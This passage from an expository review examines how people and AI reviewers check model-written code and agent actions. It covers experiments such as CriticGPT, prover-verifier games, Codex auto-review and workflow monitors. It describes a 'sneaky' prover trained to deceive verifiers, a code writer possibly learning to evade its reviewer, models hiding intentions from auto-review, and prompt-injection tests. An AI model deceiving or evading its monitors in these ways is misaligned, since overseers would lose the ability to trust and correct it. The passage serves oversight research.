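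Kaufman and colleagues also added comments in plain English to most of the assertions. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others were stricter, looser or wrong. Overall, the comments gave no benefit. People's odds of judging correctly were 42% lower with a poor comment than with an exact one, yet poor comments raised their confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. This matters because some programmers check generated code only by asking the model to explain it, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025).

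Participants tended to rate an assertion as more complete the more bugs it could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18. Ten more developers thought aloud during the task and often compared the parts of an assertion with the function's documentation. That method works poorly on `a != b`, which looks like a sensible way to express "two numbers".

### Critiques from another model

A model can also point out possible faults and leave a person to decide whether they are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to do this. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each had found the bug. The researchers trained another model to predict these ratings and rewarded CriticGPT for critiques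 that this model scored highly.

In one example from "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir-old/passwords` also starts that way, so the code would open a file outside the directory. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a function that compares whole directory names. A reviewer who tested one file inside the directory and one in an unrelated place would have missed the bug.

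Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who wrote critiques without help. These contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example, so the ten-minute limit in Wen and colleagues' experiment can't be the whole reason people miss bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

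Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those who worked alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. They mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and less often added new ones. A person working this way mainly filters the model's findings, so a fault that the model misses will probably get through.

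*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) recorded 29 professional developers for more than 50 hours as they reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. Developers who started with a generated review found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They concentrated on the places the review mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code.

Reviewers might reduce this effect by writing down their own findings before seeing the model's, although none of these experiments tested that order. They should also read the model's comments, not only its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the Haiku model from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family, set to high effort, accepted 28 wrong code changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

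Filtering an AI reviewer's comments can also be hard work. Models tend to find fault with correct code, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing its comments on her own code several times, then finding after an hour's investigation that they were right. She reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive, but that figure measures satisfaction, not how many defects people caught. She also warned that because the same model writes and reviews the code, the writer might learn to avoid what the reviewer notices.

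McAleese and colleagues tested only single critiques, whereas debate would add an opponent to challenge each criticism. They also used short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines.

### Training a model to be easy to check

A critic helps after the program exists. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, not code. Their method repeats two steps:

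1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It practises on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

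The reward always ranks a solution that fits the prover's role above one that doesn't, and ranks those that fit by the verifier's score. A helpful prover therefore can't gain by writing a persuasive wrong answer. The verifier trains on the subtle errors in sneaky solutions, and as it becomes harder to fool, the reward pushes the helpful prover more strongly towards correct solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct.

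Over successive rounds of training, people who checked solutions under time pressure became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The training had made the helpful solutions clearer, but it had also made the model better at deceiving people, so an organisation that used this method would have to be sure that the model it deployed was in the helpful role.

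When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the mathematical solutions became hard for people to evaluate. This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, where a reward for full correctness did little to hinder reviewers. But the tasks differ. Reviewers can run a program as well as read it, so they may learn something even when the code is unclear, which isn't possible with a written mathematical solution.

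The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a drop the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this drop by leaving the solver alone and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solver keeps its accuracy, but the paper leaves a proper study with human readers to future work.

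For control programs, a translation has to do exactly what the original does. Suppose the original contains the two extra Hanoi moves and the translation omits them. A person could check every line of the translation and approve it, but the original would still run with the extra moves. The simplest safeguard is to run the translation instead of the original, if it is fast enough. Otherwise someone has to prove that the two programs are equivalent, which can be as hard as checking the original.

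### Smaller parts and visible values

Wen and colleagues' examples suggest that people find faults more easily when a program has separate, named parts. But the programs before and after training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test. A fair test would give people the same program in two layouts, one divided into helper functions and one not, and compare how many faults they find in equal time.

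*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes earlier research in which people diagnosed generated spreadsheet code better when the tool split it into helper and summary columns. For example, if a formula discounts a price and then adds tax, putting the discounted price in its own column lets a reader see which step caused a wrong result without working through the whole formula.

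A helper column divides the calculation and displays the intermediate values. A display of run-time values also shows intermediate values, but for ordinary code. It shows what each variable contains as the program runs on an example, so the reader doesn't have to hold the values in working memory. The same paper on non-programmers reports that people with little programming experience can use plain-language explanations to understand and correct generated code, especially when these define the jargon and show how the code executes.

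The display helps only if someone chooses an input that exposes the fault. With the list [1, 2, 5] and a threshold of 2, the function returns True, the assertion about close numbers finds the pair 1 and 2, and every value on the screen looks right. With the list [3, 3], the display shows the function returning True and the search for a pair returning False, so the fault is hard to miss. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study would have had the same difficulty, because the simple inputs they chose would mostly have produced values that looked correct.

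Dividing a program helps less with faults that depend on how the parts interact, such as the delivery robot's open door, because each part can look correct on its own.

### Comparing the program with its action sequence

Like the earlier studies of program reading, these experiments did not compare people who saw a program with people who saw its action sequence.

An experiment could directly compare auditing programs with auditing action sequences by randomly assigning participants to review the program, the action sequence or both. Every participant would get the same statement of the goal and the prohibitions. Every participant would also get ten minutes per case, including those reviewing both, so that the results reflect the effect of having less time for each document.

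Half of the cases would contain a planted fault. The faults would have to vary, because each form of review has its own strengths:

| Planted fault | Likely advantage |
|---|---|
| A forbidden action that occurs once in a long run | The program, where the instruction takes up a line of its own |
| Two swapped arguments that put a disk on the wrong peg | The action sequence, if it is short |
| A fault in a branch that the recorded runs never take | The program |
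| A goal that differs from the user's request | Unclear |

These are predictions from the Hanoi and robot examples, and experiments with people may not confirm them. The programs should range from about five lines to 80, and the action sequences from a few dozen actions to a million. Varying the two lengths separately would show whether the program ever becomes better to read than the actions, and if so, at what length. Some programs should have no branches and others many. For programs with branches, the researchers would also have to decide who chooses the runs that participants see. A fixed set of runs might never reach the faulty branch, while participants who could request runs would be testing the program as well as reading its output.

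Researchers should count both the faulty programs that participants approve and the correct ones they reject, because a group that rejects everything will approve no faulty programs but will be useless. Researchers should also record whether participants name the actual fault, since a person can reject a program for the wrong reason.

This experiment would need about 141 people, 47 in each of three groups, to distinguish a group that catches 50% of the faults from one that catches 65%. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, takes about 167 judgements of faulty cases per group if the judgements are independent. But people who do well on one case tend to do well on others, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between each person's judgements raises the number to about 234. Each person would review ten cases, five of them faulty, because Kaufman and colleagues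 found in a pilot that attention dropped after ten items. Comparing the groups separately at each program length would take more people.

Experiments should also include faults planted by researchers and mistakes made by a model whose training rewarded approval, since one kind may be easier to find than the other. Including both would show whether Wen and colleagues' result holds for newer models.

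### Understanding the code or testing its results

Developers disagree about whether people need to understand generated code if they can test what it does. In a survey reported in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 34 software professionals (26% of the sample) said they would be comfortable putting such code into production without human review. The rest apparently wanted some review, but their preference doesn't show that review works.

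The experiments give people who rely on tested results a good argument. People misjudge programs and assertions even when they have time and a reason to be careful, and *Level Up!* (2026) reports that AI tools already produce code changes faster than people can review them. A computer can run thousands of tests without fatigue. In Wen and colleagues' study, the full set of tests identified every program that counted as wrong, including those the reviewers approved. Programmers also rely on compilers without reading the machine code that compilers produce. On this view, an organisation should put its effort into better tests and into limiting the damage a faulty program can do.

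Automated checks can be very effective when one of them examines the code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system for writing scientific software whose checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. When the researchers removed only the AI reviewer, most of the defects got through. This result supports having an AI read the code more than it supports leaving the code unread. The reviewer they chose, GPT-5.6 Sol, detected the most defects of the models they compared, but it also rejected sound changes most often. Many of its objections to those changes identified real weaknesses, usually in the tests.

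The argument for human understanding starts with the faults that tests miss. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to compare two methods, and the generated program counts some successes of one method twice. It runs without errors and passes every test of how it handles the data. Because the results look like a discovery, nobody looks for a bug, as they might have after a disappointing result. Someone who reads the scoring function can see the double count. Repeated testing and correction may not remove such a fault, because they remove only faults that make some measured result look wrong. Training that rewards a model for good results may even favour faults of this kind.

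Testing also comes too late for some actions. A program that deletes the only copy of a file, or opens a valve under a rare condition, may show no fault until it causes harm. A simulator can reveal the fault earlier, but only if someone has thought to simulate that condition. The comparison with compilers is also weaker here, because engineers build a compiler to a detailed specification and millions of people run it, while an AI system may write a control program for a single job.

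An AI reviewer can't check code against an intention that nobody wrote down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments that each used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. AI reviewers caught a given bug in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on how much specialist knowledge it required and which model did the review. One function used the wrong method to interpolate between rates. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned whether the data was sorted and then judged the function correct. A simple test could have caught the error if a specification had named the right method.

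People would still have to write or approve that specification, and Kaufman and colleagues' participants accepted about half of the wrong assertions they saw. If tests replace program review, people must judge the tests instead, and that judgement is also unreliable. But an approved test can run many times, so an hour of careful work on it may be more useful than an hour spent reading one program. This favours testing for frequent, reversible actions whose failures are easy to measure. Human reading time is better spent on the code that defines success and on the conditions that guard irreversible actions.

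## Observations of agents that act by writing programs

The reviewers in those experiments judged finished programs that nobody was waiting to run. Many current agents write a program mid-task, run it immediately and use the result to decide what to do next. The approver may have only moments to look at the program, and what it does may depend on data that nobody has read yet.

### From separate calls to one script

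An agent acts through *tools*, functions such as "look up an employee's expenses" that a developer lets it use. In the older method, the model requests one call, the application runs it, and the model reads the result before requesting the next. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of developer documentation, describes an alternative in which the model writes a script that calls the tools. Its example is a budget check on 20 employees, which would take 20 rounds with the model if each call were separate, and the model would have to read thousands of expense items. A single script can instead make all 20 lookups and return only the employees who overspent.

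Agents act by writing programs mainly because it is efficient. In Anthropic's tests on a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, scripts reduced billed input by about 38% without changing accuracy. On tasks that need only one or two calls at a time, scripts cost about 8% more, so agents have reason to use both scripts and direct calls.

Suppose the company also wants to freeze the payment cards of people who overspend. With made-up tools, the script might look like this:

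```python
staff = await list_employees({"team": "sales"})
for person in staff:
    spent = await get_expenses({"id": person["id"]})
    if spent > person["limit"]:
        await freeze_card({"id": person["id"]})
```

The word `await` makes the script wait for a tool's result. With separate calls, an approver would see a request to freeze a particular card and could look into that person's spending, but wouldn't know how many more requests were coming. The script shows them the rule for everybody, including the comparison that comes before every freeze, but it doesn't name anyone.

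The names appear during the run. In Anthropic's system, the code pauses whenever it calls a tool, and the application receives the call with its actual arguments and a label linking it to the script. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar arrangement for scripts in JavaScript. A developer can therefore have a person approve individual calls. Doing this for every call would bring back all the interruptions, and the person would have to be quick, because a call in Anthropic's system times out if the script gets no result within about four minutes.

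### What a script leaves open

Like any branching program, the card script can produce many action sequences, and its text doesn't determine which branch it will take for a given employee.

If nobody has set spending limits for new staff and the database stores the missing limits as 0, the script will freeze the card of every new employee who has bought anything. An approver who reads the five lines carefully will not catch this, because the problem is in the data.

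The tools can also change. If the finance department updates `get_expenses` to report cents instead of dollars, every figure becomes 100 times larger and the script may freeze nearly every card. Anthropic tells developers to document the format of each tool's results because the generated code depends on it. OpenAI recommends direct calls for tools without a predictable result format, so that the model can inspect the results. A tool can also change during a run. In Anthropic's system, the application resends the tool definitions each time it resumes a paused script, and the running code uses the new ones.

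A line of a program that should act once may act twice, because Anthropic's model typically retries a call that times out, even though the first request may have gone through and only the reply was late. Paying a supplier twice does harm, unlike freezing a card twice. OpenAI therefore advises developers to build tools, where possible, so that repeating a call has no further effect.

A script can settle even less if it calls a language model inside a loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can write scripts that start dozens or hundreds of other agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example that, simplified and with a different task, looks like this:

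```javascript
const found = await agent("List the files that handle logins.")
const reports = await pipeline(found.files, file =>
  agent(`Look for security faults in ${file}.`))
```

The program's first line prompts one agent for a list of files, and the rest starts another agent for each file. A reader can see how the work is divided, but not what any agent will do or how many agents there will be, since the number depends on the first agent's answer. Claude Code applies its usual permission checks to the agents' tool calls, so a person may still see some of these actions later, one at a time.

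Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a much larger job, translating a codebase from the programming language Zig into Rust. Hundreds of agents wrote the new files, with two reviewers for each file, and a loop then had agents correct the code until it compiled and passed its tests. Like the four-line planning program that acts until the goal holds, this loop is easy to read, but its text doesn't determine which corrections the agents will make.

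| How the agent works | What an approver can read beforehand | What the run decides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tool calls | The next call, with its arguments | Every later call |
| One script | The loops and conditions for all the calls | How many calls there are, and their arguments |
| A script that starts agents | The division of the work and the instructions | How many agents there are, and everything they do |

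### Approving a description

Approvers often don't read the script. Before a workflow starts, Claude Code's command-line prompt lists the workflow's planned phases, and the user can run it, cancel it or open the script. According to Anthropic, a user in manual mode sees this prompt before every run, unless they have turned it off for a saved workflow. In automatic mode, they see it only before the first launch, and some other settings skip it.

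The model writes the whole script, including the phase titles. If a phase called "Check the login files" also edited those files, the prompt would still show the harmless title. A user who chooses "yes" based on the titles is relying on the model's description of the program.

In May 2023, voters in Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency project that mixes deposits to make them harder for outsiders to trace, approved a program that did not match its description. People who hold the project's tokens vote on proposed changes, and each proposal is a program that takes effect if it passes. According to its description, this program used the same logic as an earlier proposal that had passed. Voters could also read the code, most of which matched the description, but it contained an addition that the description didn't mention.

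The proposer then replaced the approved program with a different one and took control of the project's voting. Comparing the approved proposal line by line with the earlier one would have exposed the addition, but a voter would also have had to understand what it allowed. Reading the rest perfectly would not have helped, because the program that ran was not the one people had voted on. An approval is therefore safe only if it applies to one exact text and nobody can change that text, or the code it calls, before it runs.

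### What a 99% approval rate shows

OpenAI has published figures on approvals for Codex, its programming agent. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It must ask the user before doing anything outside those limits, such as connecting to a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent answers most of these requests. This reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely effect of the action.

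Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Over a wider range of use, they report that Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it reviews and that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

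A 99% approval rate means that the reviewer rarely blocks actions, but it does not show how many of the approved actions were safe. If 7 of 720 requests are harmful, a reviewer that refuses only those seven approves 99%, and so does one that refuses seven harmless requests and approves all the harmful ones.

Tests with known harmful actions are more informative about safety. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases where the agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of cases where hidden instructions in a document or website were meant to take control of the agent. If one in every 1,000 reviewed actions went too far, a company with 72,000 reviewed actions would have 72 such actions, and Auto-review would approve about seven of them at the measured rate. Nobody knows the real proportion, and real cases may be easier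 or harder to recognise than artificial ones.

The approval rate is also weak evidence about safety because the sample consisted of actions that users had approved. Auto-review therefore mostly agreed with people, but Trębacz and colleagues write that people approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing. The experiments in which reviewers accepted about half of the wrong programs or assertions also suggest that human approval is unreliable.

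Some users had stopped judging individual programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex always to allow commands that begin with `python`. This rule lets every Python program the agent writes run outside the sandbox. Auto-review is probably safer, but it doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox, where a script could still damage the user's files. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

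### A hand-checked workflow for customer service

A program that guides many conversations is worth reading more carefully than a script that runs once. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT-5.4 turn the rules of a simulated airline, a simulated shop and a simulated telephone company into workflows, which are graphs whose nodes are steps or decisions. To take an overdue payment, for example, the agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment, and check that the bill now counts as paid.

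The graphs have 158, 104 and 127 nodes, few enough for a person to read. The conversations are far longer, so Kang and her colleagues checked the graphs instead, by hand, against the companies' rules and the tool descriptions. They checked whether the graphs covered every kind of request, ordered the steps correctly, and required authorisation before each change to an account. An automatic check flagged one tool, for switching off roaming, because no path authorised it. The researchers confirmed that no path should, because the rules allow the agent only to switch roaming on.

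During a conversation, a second model acts as a verifier. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier follows the graph from the last recorded position to the first step that is still missing, and tells the agent to do it. This raised the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts from 42% to 62% on average, and from 19% to 61% for the telephone company.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent followed the telephone company's procedure, using rules that two of them had worked out independently and then compared. The table groups the 160 test runs by result.

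| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Right outcome, with every required step in order | 90 |
| Right outcome, but a step was missing or out of order | 52 |
| Wrong outcome: the verifier sent the customer to a human when the rules allowed a repair | 10 |
| Wrong outcome: the agent needed to hand over to a human but never did | 8 |

Even with a workflow that people had checked, only 56% of runs succeeded and followed the whole procedure. Part of the explanation is that a language model decides whether the condition at each node of the graph holds, so the graph isn't executed the way a computer executes a script. A reader can confirm that the payment step comes after the customer's acceptance, but not that the verifier will correctly interpret an answer like "I suppose so". The researchers didn't establish what caused the 52 faulty successes, so it is unclear how many came from such judgements.

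Giving the agent the correct graph wasn't enough either. When Kang and colleagues put it in the agent's instructions and removed the verifier, the agent reached the right outcome in 78 of the 160 runs, compared with 142 for the full system. A person who checks such a workflow learns what the agent is supposed to do, but needs other evidence of how reliably the agent does it.

The system also enforces authorisation less strictly than the graph suggests. The graph has an authorisation node before every account change, but the system blocks only the first unauthorised change after a customer's message. It then sends the agent a correction and lets further attempts through until the next message. In a stress test with forced repeats and switches to other tools, it let through all 208 of these further attempts to change an account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws a general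 distinction between a review that can stop an action and an advisory one that records a rejection while the action remains possible. An approver must examine the software that runs the workflow, as well as the workflow itself, to know which kind they have.

### Robot programs tested one step at a time

For robots, the observed effect can count for more than the code. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RegHarness*, built a system in which a language model writes a robot's program one step at a time, such as "grasp the bowl". It adds supervision to RATs, an earlier system that usually writes and runs the whole program at once. A new step goes through the following checks in a simulator:

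1. An automatic checker and an auditor, which is also a language model, read the code. The auditor can accept, rewrite or reject it.
2. The simulator returns the scene to its starting position, repeats the steps accepted so far, and runs the new one.
3. A verifier judges whether the step achieved its goal, mainly from camera images, the code and the values it printed.
4. The auditor considers the same run and recommends keeping the step, trying again or making a new plan.

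A fixed rule keeps a step only if the run finished without errors and both the verifier and the auditor approve. Over 300 trials, the auditor rewrote almost half of the drafts before they ran. The system still rejected 1,119 of 4,440 steps, about a quarter, after running them, although a language model had read and passed the code for every step. The model saw no images at that stage, so a human engineer might have found more of the faults. But nobody can tell from a grasp command whether the fingers will close on the bowl or push it off the cabinet.

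In a second check after each run, the auditor refused 135 of the 3,400 steps that the verifier had passed, including one where the robot had picked up the wrong bowl. A simple measurement also helped. If the robot should be holding something but its gripper has closed almost completely, the system rejects the step whatever the images seem to show. But in three of the failed trials that combined the new supervision with the original library of robot skills, this rule had wrongly rejected a grasp that lifted the bowl.

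Checking every step still didn't guarantee the right result. In one trial, the robot was meant to fetch tomato sauce. The program found no object with that name and used a bottle instead, and all eight steps passed because each met its own goal. Only the benchmark's test of the final scene showed that something was wrong, and the next plan picked up the right can. Of the 40 trials that Liu and colleagues' system never solved, 20 involved a wrong object or part, or a misread instruction.

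The full system solved 158 of 180 trials, compared with 71 for RATs. Most of that gain came from a better library of robot skills, which raised RATs to 135 without the new supervision. The supervision alone raised it to 105. RATs' own mode for testing one step at a time solved only 46 trials. When a step had failed four times, that mode kept it so that the plan could continue, and almost half of the steps it kept were unverified. Liu and colleagues didn't test the system without the auditor, so the auditor's contribution is unknown. On a real robot arm, which can't reset the world between attempts, an adapted version succeeded in 28 of 45 trials and RATs in 21, a difference that could be chance.

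### Showing the actions before they happen

When a program's text doesn't determine which actions it will take, a developer can have the agent work them out first and show them to a person. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval. In its example, a script looks up a product's stock and demand and returns both figures along with the shortage. The approver can check the subtraction before anyone changes the inventory.

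For the card script, this means removing the last line and returning a list of the selected employees with their spending and limits. A manager would notice the problem at once if the list showed ten newcomers with a limit of 0, or a salesperson who had apparently spent $400,000 on lunches, although the script had looked fine. The application should then freeze exactly the cards on the approved list rather than run the original script, which would read the data again and might choose different people.

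This works because the script can identify whom to freeze without freezing anyone. When later actions depend on the results of earlier ones, as when an agent changes a setting and then reacts to what the system does, listing all the actions in advance requires a simulator.

Simulated previews can also be wrong, even when the program doesn't change. RATs normally rehearses each program once before the run that counts, with the same starting scene and random seed. Liu and colleagues compared 741 of these pairs and found that the outcome differed in 76, or about 10%. Most of the matching pairs were programs that failed both times. There were 77 successful rehearsals and 71 successful real runs, so only about 36 programs succeeded twice. A successful rehearsal was therefore followed by failure slightly more often than by success. Previews of database lookups should be much more dependable, but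 anyone who relies on a preview needs to know how often it matches the run.

### Limits on what the script can touch

A preview is of little use if the list has 50,000 entries. The developer can instead restrict what any script can do. OpenAI runs each generated program in a fresh environment without direct access to the network or a general file system, so it can affect the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled. Anthropic doesn't let scripts call its tools for operating a computer or web browser, where a single click could do almost anything.

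OpenAI also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, including those made by a script. For the card script, the application could refuse to freeze the card of anyone outside the sales team, or to freeze more than three cards in a day. The three-card cap would hold even if the limits in the database were wrong, `get_expenses` switched to cents, or a language model made the decision inside the loop. An approver could rely on the cap without predicting any of these problems.

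The application might still freeze the wrong three cards. Limits cap the damage, and someone has to set them low enough that the damage is acceptable but high enough that the work can be done. The limits also have to apply to every attempt, unlike the account check in PolicyGuide.

### Records that connect results to actions

When a script has finished, the agent usually sees only its final output. In the budget example, the agent sees a list of names but not the results of the 20 lookups. If it reports that five people overspent, its report alone doesn't show whether the script looked up all 20 employees or stopped after 12. The application can keep a record of the lookups, because both OpenAI and Anthropic label each call with the program run that made it. A reviewer can use these labels to trace the agent's claim back to the individual lookups.

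Claude Code also saves the script of every workflow and each agent's result. It blocks the script's access to the clock and to random numbers, so that a restarted run makes the same requests. According to Anthropic, completed agents then return their saved results, but if an agent reruns and gives a different answer, the agents that start after it may have to rerun too. Anthropic designed this for resuming interrupted work, and it also lets a reviewer with the script and saved results work out why each agent received its instructions, though not why it answered as it did.

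For a long task, such a record can be as hard to read as any other trace. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to organise it. A program that uses no language model divides the record into pieces and notes where each came from. It then groups the pieces into units that contain the user's request, the agent's actions and its response, and links related units in a graph. A monitoring model reads the graph and reports decisions that the user should check, with references to the original steps.

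The method was tested on 100 real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did, such as a clean-up that risked deleting saved data. The monitor was given only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. Across eight models and three measures, using the graph improved 22 of 24 scores, mostly by a few points out of 100. No score exceeded 61, so the monitors still missed or only partly identified many of the decisions users had objected to.

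In another test, Sun and colleagues planted changes in software that left all its existing tests passing. One change made a program that scores answers accept a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match. The graph helped monitors find the evidence for these changes too. A person who is shown the altered line and the relevant sentence in the documentation can check the finding in a minute without reading the rest of the code. The experiment measured how well models found this evidence. Sun and colleagues illustrate human use of the graph with five research tasks, but they didn't measure whether it improved people's decisions.
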